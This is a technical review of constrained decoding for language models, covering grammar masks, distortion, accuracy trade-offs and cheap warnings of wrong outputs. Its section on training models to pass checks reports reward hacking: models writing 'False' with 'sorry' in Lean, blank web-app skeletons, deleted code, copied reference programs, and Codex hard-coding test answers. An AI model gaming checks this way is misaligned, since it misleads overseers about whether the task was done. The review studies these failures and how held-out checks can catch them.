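1. A parser, which tracks the grammatical structure of the text, updates its state. Here it expects a number.
2. The software works out which tokens to permit. A token qualifies only if at least one legal output begins with the text so far followed by that token.
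3. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
4. A *mask* sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
5. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. It then draws a token and returns to the first step.

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
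| `4` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `1` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `unknown` | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The second step is the hardest to program, because a model's tokens don't match the units of a grammar. One token may contain half of a function's name, and another may contain a bracket, a comma and the start of the next word. The software therefore also has to track its position inside an unfinished word. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that earlier tools took either more than a second per token or more than half an hour to prepare for a new grammar. The paper's tool needs 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The paper also reports that some existing tools masked legal tokens by mistake.

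The TypeScript system of Mündler and colleagues draws a token, checks it, and draws another if the check fails. The resulting probabilities are the same as with a mask.

### Feasible mass and distortion

In the table, the permitted tokens have a combined probability of 0.40 before the mask. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this sum the *feasible mass*. If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and α is the feasible mass, the probability after the mask is

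*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / α for a permitted token, and 0 for any other.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p* to *q* measures how far the mask has moved the model from its own preferences. It is the average of ln(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)), weighted by *q*. But *q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*) equals 1/α for every permitted token, so the average is simply

distortion at one step = ln(1/α).

The distortion is zero if the model would have chosen only permitted tokens anyway, 0.92 if those tokens had a combined probability of 40% (a feasible mass of 0.40), and 4.6 if they had a combined probability of 1%. The distortions at successive steps add up, so a long output can drift far from what the model would have written.

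In one example from Reddy and colleagues, a model solves the equation 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 under a schema that has room only for the final answer. The model would naturally have begun with a word such as "Ok", but the mask required a curly bracket. The feasible mass was close to zero for the first few tokens and below 0.53 throughout. The model answered 27 instead of 14. It seems to have given an intermediate result, since 27 is the value of 2*x* − 1. The distortion could have caused this error, but so could the schema, which left the model no room to finish its working.

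### Legal steps and legal outputs

A mask checks only whether a legal ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one. Masking step by step is therefore different from sampling freely and keeping only the legal outputs.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with binary strings of five digits. A string that starts with 0 may contain only 0s, while a string that starts with 1 may continue in any way. The 17 legal strings are therefore 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each position. It then produces each of the 32 possible strings with probability 1/32, so 00000 should make up 1/17 of the legal outputs.

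With a mask, the all-zero string appears half the time. Both digits are legal at the first step, so the model starts with 0 in half of all cases, and the mask then permits only 0s. The other 16 strings split the remaining half equally, so each has a probability of 1/32.

Alpay and Senturk (2026) give the exact correction in *Attention Meets Reachability*. The software should multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to finish legally. That chance is 1/16 after a first digit of 0, while a legal finish is certain after a 1. The two digits should therefore have odds of 1 to 16, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17. Masking is exact at a given step only if the chance of finishing legally is the same for every permitted token.

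The error can be larger when the model favors some outputs over others. In an example by Alpay and Senturk, the only legal outputs are *a* and *ba*. The model starts with *b* 40% of the time, but then rarely writes the *a* that would make the output legal, so only about 6% of the legal outputs it produces unaided are *ba*. With a mask, that share rises to 40%, because the mask forces the model to write *a* after every *b*.

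Some distortion is unavoidable, because any method that produces only legal outputs has to move probability away from illegal ones. In the binary example, the minimum distortion is ln(32/17), or 0.63, and masking causes 1.39.

### Corrections and their cost

The simplest correction, called rejection, is to let the model write freely and discard illegal outputs until a legal one appears. This exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities for the legal outputs. It takes about two attempts on average for the binary strings, but a thousand if only one output in a thousand is legal.

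Other methods learn from the failures. One, ASAp, records dead ends and makes later samples less likely to enter them. Özgü and colleagues tested it with the model Mistral 7B on 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers. ASAp took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for ordinary masking. On a full grammar for database queries, a single output took about 84 minutes.

Sequential Monte Carlo builds several outputs in parallel. At every step, the software multiplies each partial output's weight by the feasible mass. It occasionally drops partial outputs with low weights and copies those with high ones. A binary string that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each of the next four steps and ends with the correct weight, 1/16 of that of the others. But the model must run separately for each partial output, so ten of them need roughly ten times the computation.

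Before choosing a token, lookahead methods estimate the chance that the output will finish legally. Some train a simpler model to imitate the language model and calculate the chance from that, but these can't handle every kind of grammar. Özgü and colleagues instead collected 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar and trained a small predictor on them to estimate the chance from the parser's state, any unfinished word and the candidate token. Training takes at most five minutes, and generation takes at most 1.25 times as long as with masking. On average, the results were four to five times closer to the right proportions than with masking alone, though masking was closer on a few grammars.

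These corrections all restore the relative probabilities that the model itself assigns to legal outputs. If the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, even a perfect correction will preserve that ranking.

Reddy and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the model first writes a draft without the mask, then writes the final output with the mask on and the draft in view. After working through the equation in the draft, the model puts more probability on tokens in the required format, so feasible mass is higher. In the example, it also gave the right answer, 14, a probability of almost 1. Across six models and four sets of problems, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The method requires a second round of generation, although a smaller model can do it.

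### The constraint tax in small models

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured how a strict schema affects models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 artificial problems, such as two-step arithmetic and simple logic. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a mask enforced it.

The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The table uses the published percentages to show what happened to the violations per 1,000 outputs. Its last column is one output short because of rounding.

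| Outputs | Prompt only | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 120 | 110 |
| Valid but wrong | 495 | 889 |
| Invalid, with the right answer | 77 | 0 |
| Invalid, with a wrong answer | 308 | 0 |

With the mask, a program that reads only valid JSON would have received 110 right answers instead of 120, and 394 more wrong ones.

Without the mask, invalid outputs were about as likely as valid ones to contain the right answer, at roughly 20% each, but the pattern differed by task. In arithmetic, 43% of invalid outputs were right, compared with 10% of valid ones. In logic problems, 14% of invalid outputs were right, compared with 82% of valid ones. When the mask removed the violations in arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%.

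The effect on accuracy also depended on the model. Both Qwen models lost accuracy, but SmolLM2 gained because it wrote JSON so poorly without constraints. Accuracy for a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the problem is not limited to the very smallest models.

In a smaller test with four models, Ray varied where the model could reason. With a mask that allowed only an answer, 26.8% of outputs were valid and correct. Adding a field for reasoning before the answer raised this to 36.5%, and letting the model reason freely before the mask applied raised it to 40.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model reason before answering, even under a mask. The same may be true of the drafts Reddy and colleagues used.

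Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into JSON for a calendar program. All its outputs were valid with or without the mask, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. When one request asked for a 30-minute meeting, the masked output had the right person, date, time and topic but a length of 180 minutes, and a calendar would have accepted it. All 104 failures with the mask had the wrong length, and 102 had no other error.

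### When masking cannot reduce accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues dispute that masking is to blame for such losses. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), they prove that a mask cannot make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. The proof uses the fact that each step divides the probability of a permitted token by the feasible mass. The probability of a complete legal output is therefore

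probability with the mask = probability without it / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α*ₙ*),

where α₁ to α*ₙ* are the feasible masses along the way. None of them can exceed 1, so the probability of a legal output rises or stays the same. In the binary example, 00000 rises from 1/32 to 1/2 and the other legal strings stay at 1/32.

The proof holds only if the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask, and the mask permits the correct answer. Answers in any other format must also count as wrong, even ones a person would accept, such as "The answer is 14" when the prompt asked for JSON.

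Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and on joining the last letters of several names. The models did at least as well with the mask as without it. The largest gain was on school mathematics, where Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside the JSON. It almost never produced the required format unaided, and the mask raised its accuracy from 0% to 86.7%. Some masks also restricted the answer itself, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. The largest such gain was for Llama 3 8B on the names task, where it reasoned freely and then wrote its answer under a mask that permitted exactly four letters. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters *a*, *a*, *d* and *y* but then wrote *aaday*, which the mask changed to *aady*.

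This was a local slip after sound reasoning, and blocking the violation produced the right answer. A mask that enforced only the JSON format did not help Llama, so Llama's whole gain came from information about the answer's length. Some of the other gains depend on strict scoring. The researchers counted correct JSON as invalid if the model wrapped it in code-block markers, although many programs would accept such output.

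The results also support letting the model reason before the mask applies. Llama got 71.0% of the names problems right when it reasoned freely first, but 2.0% when it had to reason inside the JSON, even with the mask.

Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the mask, but the two results are compatible. They found that asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by at most about 5 percentage points, while adding a mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. They counted right answers in any format for that comparison, but elsewhere they report how many answers were both right and valid. The table combines both sets of figures, assuming that the prompts were the same.

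| Model size (parameters) | Right in any format, no mask | Right and valid, no mask | Right with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 billion | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8 billion | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues would compare the last two columns, and by that standard the mask did almost no harm. But it preserved very few of the answers that had been right but in the wrong format. Without the mask, the largest model gave about 24 of these answers per 100 problems. With the mask, its share of right answers was less than one percentage point above the share that had been both right and valid without it. On balance, nearly all of these answers became valid but wrong. Many of the originals probably contained working that the schema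 had no room for.

In the calendar task, all 200 outputs were valid without the mask, so a mask that enforced the same rules would have had almost nothing to remove. The proof therefore implies that, if the prompts were also the same, accuracy should not have fallen except by chance. The mask may have been stricter than the validity check, perhaps about spaces or field order, or the prompts or software may have differed. Almost all the errors were in one field, so a specific fault seems more likely than a general loss of ability. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy under a mask changed with the software that ran it.

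Small differences in the text that the mask forces a model to write can matter, because that text becomes part of the model's input. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed only the name of the reasoning field, from `steps` to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. This raised accuracy on school mathematics from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. Both versions used a mask and had the same structure.

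### Checkers that block legal outputs

An incomplete checker can cause the mask to block the correct answer, and the proof then no longer applies. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied the TypeScript checker that Mündler and colleagues built, using the same six models. The checker does not support several ordinary TypeScript features, such as calling a function defined later in the program. Without a mask, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of them.

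One program was supposed to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. The model began to call `isPalindrome`, a function it was going to define later. The checker permitted `is` but blocked the rest, so the model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. It then wrote a helper function, `isN`, that it never called. The program compiled but gave the wrong answers.

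The binary strings have the same problem. The first part, `is`, was legal, but the model's most likely continuation was not, and the mask left only unlikely ones. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

Biagiola and colleagues found that fewer programs passed the tests with the mask than without it across almost all models and settings. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the share fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. Mündler and colleagues got more working programs with the same mask, probably because they used it only on programs that had failed to compile. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program, so it could also spoil programs that would have worked.

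The researchers tested whether incompleteness was the cause by using TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for them to build a complete grammar. With this grammar, the share of files that exactly matched the correct one rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters that rarely made syntax errors.

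Then they changed the grammar so that the mask forbade a space before an equals sign. TOML makes this space optional, so `port = 80` and `port=80` mean the same. Qwen3-Coder-Next's share of exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9% and Gemma's fell from 48.1% to 28.6%, while Qwen2.5's hardly changed. Forbidding comments did not harm any model's results, presumably because the task seldom required any.

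The 97% loss is an extreme case. About 97% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's outputs exceeded the time or length limit, so a user would have seen that something had failed rather than received a valid but wrong file.

Training a model to write what the checker accepts can reduce the damage from constrained decoding. After such training, Qwen2.5 32B passed 77.6% of the HumanEval tests with the TypeScript mask, up from 72.3%, but it still passed 82.0% without the mask. The training rewarded the model only for satisfying the checker, not for writing correct programs.

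### Right answers or valid mistakes

The table below uses the published figures to compare what replaced the violations. Each row gives the change, in percentage points, when the researchers added a mask. For TOML, "right" means an exact match.

| Test | Valid outputs | Valid and right | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, TOML, complete grammar | +28.3 | +16.8 | +11.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, Ray's problems | +53.2 | +15.8 | +37.4 |
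| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Ray's problems | +45.7 | −6.1 | +51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ray's problems | +16.6 | −12.6 | +29.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B, TypeScript, high randomness | +6.5 | −1.4 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, TOML, no space before `=` | −88.8 | −60.6 | −28.2 |

Gemma's TOML files are the most encouraging case, with about 59 more correct files for every 100 more valid ones. The task was to copy given information into a set format, so a model could get the information right and still make a syntax error. A complete grammar prevents such errors without otherwise interfering. The names task is similar because the model produced the letters in unconstrained reasoning before the mask applied.

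SmolLM2 gained about 30 right answers for every 100 extra valid outputs. For the two Qwen models, the mask added only wrong answers and also replaced some right ones. These models had to solve a problem in a format that left no room for intermediate steps.

CodeLlama produced slightly fewer correct programs with constrained decoding. That drop could be due to chance, but the extra valid programs can have brought almost no net gain in correct ones. The cause may be the incomplete checker, the model's limited ability, or both. The pass rates of the repaired TypeScript programs also suggest that stronger models turn more of their blocked violations into working code.

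Ray recommends that companies record how many outputs are valid but wrong, as well as how many are valid. The mask increased validity in the first five rows of the table but reduced the number of right answers in three of them.

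## What warning remains once violations are prevented or trained away?

To count valid but wrong outputs, as Ray recommends, a company needs to know the right answers. Evidence from the decoding software is easier to collect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, point out that a mask restricts what the decoder can emit without changing which tokens the model rates as likely. The model still computes a probability for every forbidden token, and the software can record the sum of these probabilities before setting them to zero.

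### Recording the removed probability

The removed probability at a step is 1 minus the feasible mass, or 0.60 in the JSON form that asked for an age. Logging this takes only one number per step, but there are several ways to combine the numbers across a whole output. The table shows three invented outputs of 100 tokens each. The distortion at a step is again ln(1/feasible mass), and an intervention is a step where the mask blocked the model's most likely token.

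| Output | Feasible mass | Sum of distortions | Lowest feasible mass | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 at every step | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 0.37 at one step, 1 at the others | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| C | 0.40 at ten steps, 1 at the others | 9.2 | 0.40 | 10 |

Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, these sums mean that the mask made A and B about 2.7 times as probable and C about 9,500 times as probable. The sum tends to grow with output length, and it cannot distinguish many slight interventions from one strong one. The minimum can make this distinction, but it ignores how often the mask intervened. The count treats a blocked token that the model only slightly preferred the same as one it was almost certain to write.

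Output C could be a configuration file in which the mask blocked a space that the model would otherwise have put before every equals sign. Its sum and count are the highest, although the cause is a single harmless habit. In output B, the mask could have replaced an invented function name. No published work seems to compare how well the three measures predict residual errors.

A log also records only violations of the rules that the mask enforces. Zhang and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-0.6B write code in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors. An ordinary grammar permitted 32,451 tokens at the start of a name, and the model used a data buffer, `ictensorA_dsp`, that the program had never declared. This grammar allowed any well-formed name, so a log would not have counted the probability of this one as removed. It would have done so under a stricter mask that permitted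 only declared buffers.

Models can give invented names a high probability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, wrote `T.Buffer`, which comes from a related language, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor` in every unconstrained sample. A high removed probability there would be a sign that the model was confusing the two languages, which could cause other mistakes too.

### A test with lists of tools

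In August 2026, Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether removed probability predicts the harm a mask does. Models read a request and a list of ten software tools, then had to name the right tool or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with the right tool on the list and once without it. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered in English and Korean under three conditions:

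- The model could write up to 256 tokens, with no mask.
- The software stopped the model at the end of the first line, with no mask.
- The software stopped the model at the end of the first line, and a mask permitted only the ten names and "None".

Five repeats brought the total to 36,000 requests. Masking improved tool choice over free generation for every combination of model and language. But in four of the six, it made the models clearly worse at answering "None" when they should, by up to 29.5 percentage points.

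The second condition separates the effect of the mask from the effect of stopping early. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered accuracy on the "None" questions by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and third conditions would have shown almost no change.

The mask turned 698 wrong answers from the unmasked one-line format into a correct "None". Of these, 545 had been unreadable, and not one of the 698 had been a correct decision that the scoring rule rejected. Lee concludes that the mask repaired the output without improving the model's judgment. The accuracy figures imply that the mask also turned about 1,180 correct "None" answers into wrong ones.

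The repaired answers do not prove that the model knew the answers. The prompts for these questions included two worked examples answered "None", which may have made that answer more likely once the mask removed everything unreadable. Across a larger set of 16 models, the mask's benefit depended on how often a model was wrong without it. Lee could not show that it mattered whether those wrong answers were unreadable or readable but wrong.

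Lee measured removed probability at the first token of the unmasked one-line answers. Above about 0.48, it strongly predicted how much the mask would reduce accuracy on a question, but below that point it did not predict the reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the breakpoint runs from 0.32 to 0.52. Lee added the breakpoint analysis after seeing the data.

In a related analysis, Lee took questions that a model had correctly answered "None" in both languages without the mask, and recorded which answers the mask made wrong. Lee groups the answers into ten bands by how much probability the mask removed, which is enough to estimate an AUROC for how well that amount separates the answers that became wrong from those that stayed correct.

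| Model | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The measure was therefore useless for the smallest model and fairly good for the largest in English. These estimates are rough because many of the answers are repeats of the same question. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the result, since the link in the two larger models hardly changed when Lee controlled for how often each question was answered correctly without the mask.

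Removed probability did not explain the difference between languages either. It was higher on average in Korean for all three models, yet in the smallest and largest models the mask broke fewer of the correct answers in Korean than in English. When the removed probability was between 0.26 and 0.63, the largest model lost 71% of its correct answers in English but 13% in Korean. A threshold chosen on English requests would raise too many false alarms in Korean. The English losses also began to rise well below the breakpoint of 0.48, so it is not a safe general rule.

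A high removed probability can also precede an improvement. Among answers that were wrong without the mask, those with a higher removed probability were more likely to be corrected when the mask was applied, and this pattern was clear in the smallest and largest models. A high value is better evidence that the mask changed the answer than that the final answer is wrong.

### Harmless reasons for a high value

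A model may give most of its probability to a forbidden token that means the same as a permitted one. It might start to write "no tool" where the mask requires "None", or leave out a quotation mark that JSON needs. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. Lee treated both forms as permitted, because otherwise the probability of a correct answer could have been counted as removed.

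Introductory words have a much larger effect. When Lee gave the models the same requests in their usual chat format, they tended to begin by repeating part of the prompt. The median removed probability, which had ranged from 0.27 to 0.80 across models and languages, now ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. For the 1.7B model in English, it rose from 0.33 to 1.00, while the share of unreadable answers fell from 15.0% to 0.2%. When nearly every answer has a value close to 1, the measure cannot separate good answers from bad ones.

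One solution is to let the model write its introduction freely and start recording when the answer begins. Thresholds should also be set using outputs in the same format and language. Even then, the log cannot show when the model confidently chooses the wrong tool, because every tool on the list is permitted.

Many hosted models do not provide token probabilities, or provide only those of the most likely tokens. A partial list gives a lower bound on the total probability of forbidden tokens, because it leaves out the less likely ones. Lee's lists covered 98% of the probability on average, so they missed little.

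Users of hosted models can instead turn off the constraint for a sample of requests and count the violations. In *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models fill in JSON templates from images, GPT-4o broke the template in 7.6% of its answers when only the prompt described it. GPT-5 broke it in 0.3%, so a user would need about 300 requests to find one violation.

### Training models to pass a check

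Unlike a mask, which leaves the model unchanged, training changes the model's probabilities. If training makes violations rarer, it should usually also lower the probability that a mask would remove. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Validity checks are convenient for scoring because they take little compute and need no answer key.

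Violations can fall much faster than other errors. *SO-Bench* trained a 3-billion-parameter model using a reward based mainly on the share of correct fields, with a small penalty for invalid JSON and a 20% reduction for breaking the template. For comparison, it also trained the same model on a similar number of answers written by stronger models.

| Training | Answers that broke the template | Fields wrong or missing |
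|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.0% | 52.9% |
| Learning from written answers | 18.7% | 45.1% |

Reinforcement learning cut violations by about a third but field errors by only 3%. Training on written answers reduced both more, but violations still fell faster. It was probably easier for the model to learn the structure of a template than to get better at reading the images.

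A model rewarded only for passing a validity check can learn to pass it without doing the task. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to translate mathematical problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the model was rewarded only for translations that Lean's compiler accepted, it learned to write a theorem that states `False`, followed by `sorry`, a word that tells Lean to accept a missing proof. All its translations compiled, but none matched the original problem.

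The opposite experiment, in which only a language model's judgment of the meaning counted, also failed because the trained model copied ordinary English into its answers. About 75% passed the meaning check, but almost none were valid Lean. Requiring both checks worked much better, raising the share of translations that passed both from 4% to 26% on a set of undergraduate problems.

The same thing happened with web apps in *BoT-GRPO* (2026). When rewards came only from a compiler and a style checker, the share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but the model learned to write a bare skeleton that displayed a blank page, and the apps' judged quality did not improve. Adding a language model that judged whether the app did what the user asked restored the quality gains, and the share that compiled went above 90%.

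In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix programs that did not compile. An agent can pass the compiler by deleting the faulty code or replacing it with a function that does nothing. When compiling was the only goal, the share of programs that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated or fell slightly. Giving half the reward for compiling and half for a correct repair, along with scores for individual steps, raised the share of correct repairs from 38.5% to 53.5%. But late in training, about 40% of the repairs that compiled were still wrong.

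### Why the warning weakens

Training on a check can make violations rarer without making them less informative. In the example of 1,000 answers, 20 of the 200 bad answers and 8 of the 800 good ones contained violations. If training removes three quarters of the violations from each group and changes nothing else, 5 bad answers and 2 good ones still contain violations. The likelihood ratio is still 10, but the check now misses 195 of the 200 bad answers.

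The ratio itself falls if training removes violations mainly from bad answers. If 2 of the 200 bad answers and 8 of the 800 good ones still contain violations, the ratio is 1. This could happen if a model learns to write something safe and empty whenever it can't do the task.

*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, gives a reason to expect this. Smaller models often copied or called the slower reference program they were supposed to replace. According to *Kevin*, this usually happens when a task is too hard for the model, because shortcuts are then likely to be the only answers that earn a reward. Training would therefore remove the warning on the hardest tasks, where users need it most.

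The project switched to a stronger model, which still took shortcuts by rewriting only the easy operations and leaving the important ones to the existing library. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used certain library functions. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained models to write formal program specifications, likewise banned `sorry` and other ways of getting Lean to accept unproved statements. Such rules improve the reward, but once they are part of it, they no longer provide independent evidence about the model's answers.

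Some checks now find few violations. *VERIRL* (2025), a study of code for designing computer chips, measures only whether the designs work, because modern models rarely make syntax errors.

### Checks kept out of training

A held-out check plays no part in the reward, so shortcuts that satisfy the training check may still fail it. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests to work with and kept another hidden. One agent, Codex, had to write a C compiler but built a lookup table of answers instead. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

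Such deliberate tricks were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent built parts that passed their own tests but did not work together. The hidden tests combined several features, so they caught these failures. Hidden tests that only repeated the visible ones with different numbers might have missed them.

The held-out check also needs to catch errors that the training check misses. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a flaw in one version of Lean's compiler. Running more proofs through the same compiler would not have exposed the problem. The paper calls for auditing proofs with Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies them.

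People can review a sample as a held-out check. Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 Lean translations from their trained model and 100 from another model without this training. The reviewers accepted 38.8% for the trained model and 25.0% for the other, while a language model judge accepted 50.4% and 37.4%, respectively. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so there was no sign that training had taught the model to fool the judge.

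A model sometimes improves more on held-out checks than on the check used in training. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model then used the checklist to accept or reject a sentence from a report, and the first model earned a reward when that verdict was right.

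The researchers measured the gap between how often a checker accepted true sentences and how often it accepted false ones. On new patients, the gap widened by 6.6 percentage points when measured with the checker used in training. It widened by 12.6 points when measured with a simple rule and by 11.8 points with a medical language model, neither of which was used in training. The improvement therefore did not come only from satisfying the training checker.

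However, the checkers treated blanks differently, which can make them disagree about how much a model has improved. In an earlier set of cases, marking every finding that the checklist left out as "absent" raised the gain measured by the training checker from 3.8 to 6.0 points and lowered the gain measured by the medical model from 7.0 to 3.1. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them was statistically clear.

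## How do validity checks compare with other cheap warnings, and how should a failure be handled?

Validity checks catch fewer errors as models improve. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), models annotated programs so that a verifier could prove them correct. About 27% of GPT-4's attempts had syntax errors, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user needs a different warning for the 99% without syntax errors. The warnings that take little extra work are the confidence a model states when asked, the probabilities it gave its tokens, the length of the answer, and whether the model gives the same answer again.

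### Cost, coverage and accuracy

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) compared several of these warnings on a small model that runs on Apple devices, using factual questions and school mathematics problems. The model's stated confidence was nearly always about 99%, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Answer length was useless for factual questions but moderately informative in mathematics, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard. Agreement among five answers was the best signal for both. The researchers also trained a classifier on 15 features that a user can see in a single answer, such as readability and hedging, but it did little better than guessing on answers the model gave with high confidence.

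In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 measures on four open models. One was token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Others used disagreement among samples or a model's judgement of the program. No measure was consistently best. In one example, a wrong program compared only neighbouring items in a list instead of every pair, but its average token confidence was similar to a correct program's.

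| Warning | Extra work per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Validity check | Usually under a second of computing | 0.50–0.55 for TypeScript, 0.57 for molecules |
| Visible features of the text | Almost none | 0.55 |
| Length | None | 0.513 for facts, 0.680 for mathematics |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | 0.529 for facts, 0.519 for mathematics |
| Best of 17 measures, including token entropy | From none to ten samples | 0.598–0.696 for code |
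| Agreement among five answers | Four more answers | 0.749 for facts, 0.789 for mathematics |

The first row comes from the repaired TypeScript programs and GPT-4's repaired molecule strings, so it includes only errors that remained after repair. The rows cover different tasks and models, so small differences between them mean little.

AUROC also understates the value of rare but strong warnings. The check on GPT-4's molecules caught only 14% of the wrong ones, but wrong molecules were about 19 times as likely to fail it as right ones (a likelihood ratio of 19). Checking whether repeated samples agree tends to catch more errors, but each warning is weaker evidence. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), GPT-5.1 answered each question five times by writing database queries. On the Spider benchmark, 73 of 983 answers were wrong.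 Flagging answers that fewer than four of the five samples matched would catch 33 of the wrong ones (45%) and also flag 61 of the 910 right ones (7%), a likelihood ratio of 6.7. Five samples take about five times as much computation as one. On a second benchmark, BIRD, they used about 171,000 input tokens per question and took a median of 18 seconds.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. The highest token entropy in an answer did no better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final result. They also define an "absurdity flag" for outputs that contain logical impossibilities but report no result for it, so the study doesn't show whether an impossibility check would have done better than token entropy.

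### When repeated answers agree on a mistake

Agreement can only reveal errors that vary between samples. It worked well for predicted drug positions, where the errors mostly scattered. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that agreement among five readings of invoices and order forms had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.73. They explain that models often misread a field the same way every time.

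Missing information can have the same effect. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked questions about documents that give ordinary words special meanings, but withheld the definitions. One contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names on an attached list. Without that definition, a model answered wrongly when asked whether a distributor must report misuse of a similar name not on the list. On a set of artificial questions about redefined common words, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.557, and stated confidence had one of 0.463. Across all 761 artificial questions, one model's first answer was wrong 229 times, and in 93 of those cases all ten later samples repeated the mistake.

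A validity check can help when a model repeatedly makes a mistake that breaks a rule, such as giving a carbon atom five bonds, because the check doesn't depend on the samples disagreeing. It doesn't help when the wrong answers break no rule.

Confidence scores can also work well on a narrow task. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) scored each page by its least confident field. In one task, 2,702 pages scored at least 0.99, and only 19 of them were wrong. This threshold sent 97.2% of the wrong pages to full review. In another task, reading owners' details, only 0.6% of pages reached the threshold, so it saved almost no reviews.

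### Adding validity checks to other warnings

Venkat and Anjali measured what validity checks add to agreement among samples. Their combined score starts with the share of samples that match the answer shown. It falls if, for example, a query names a table that does not exist or joins two columns whose values hardly overlap, or if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the returned rows. A language model also looks for problems, so not all of the checks are strict rules.

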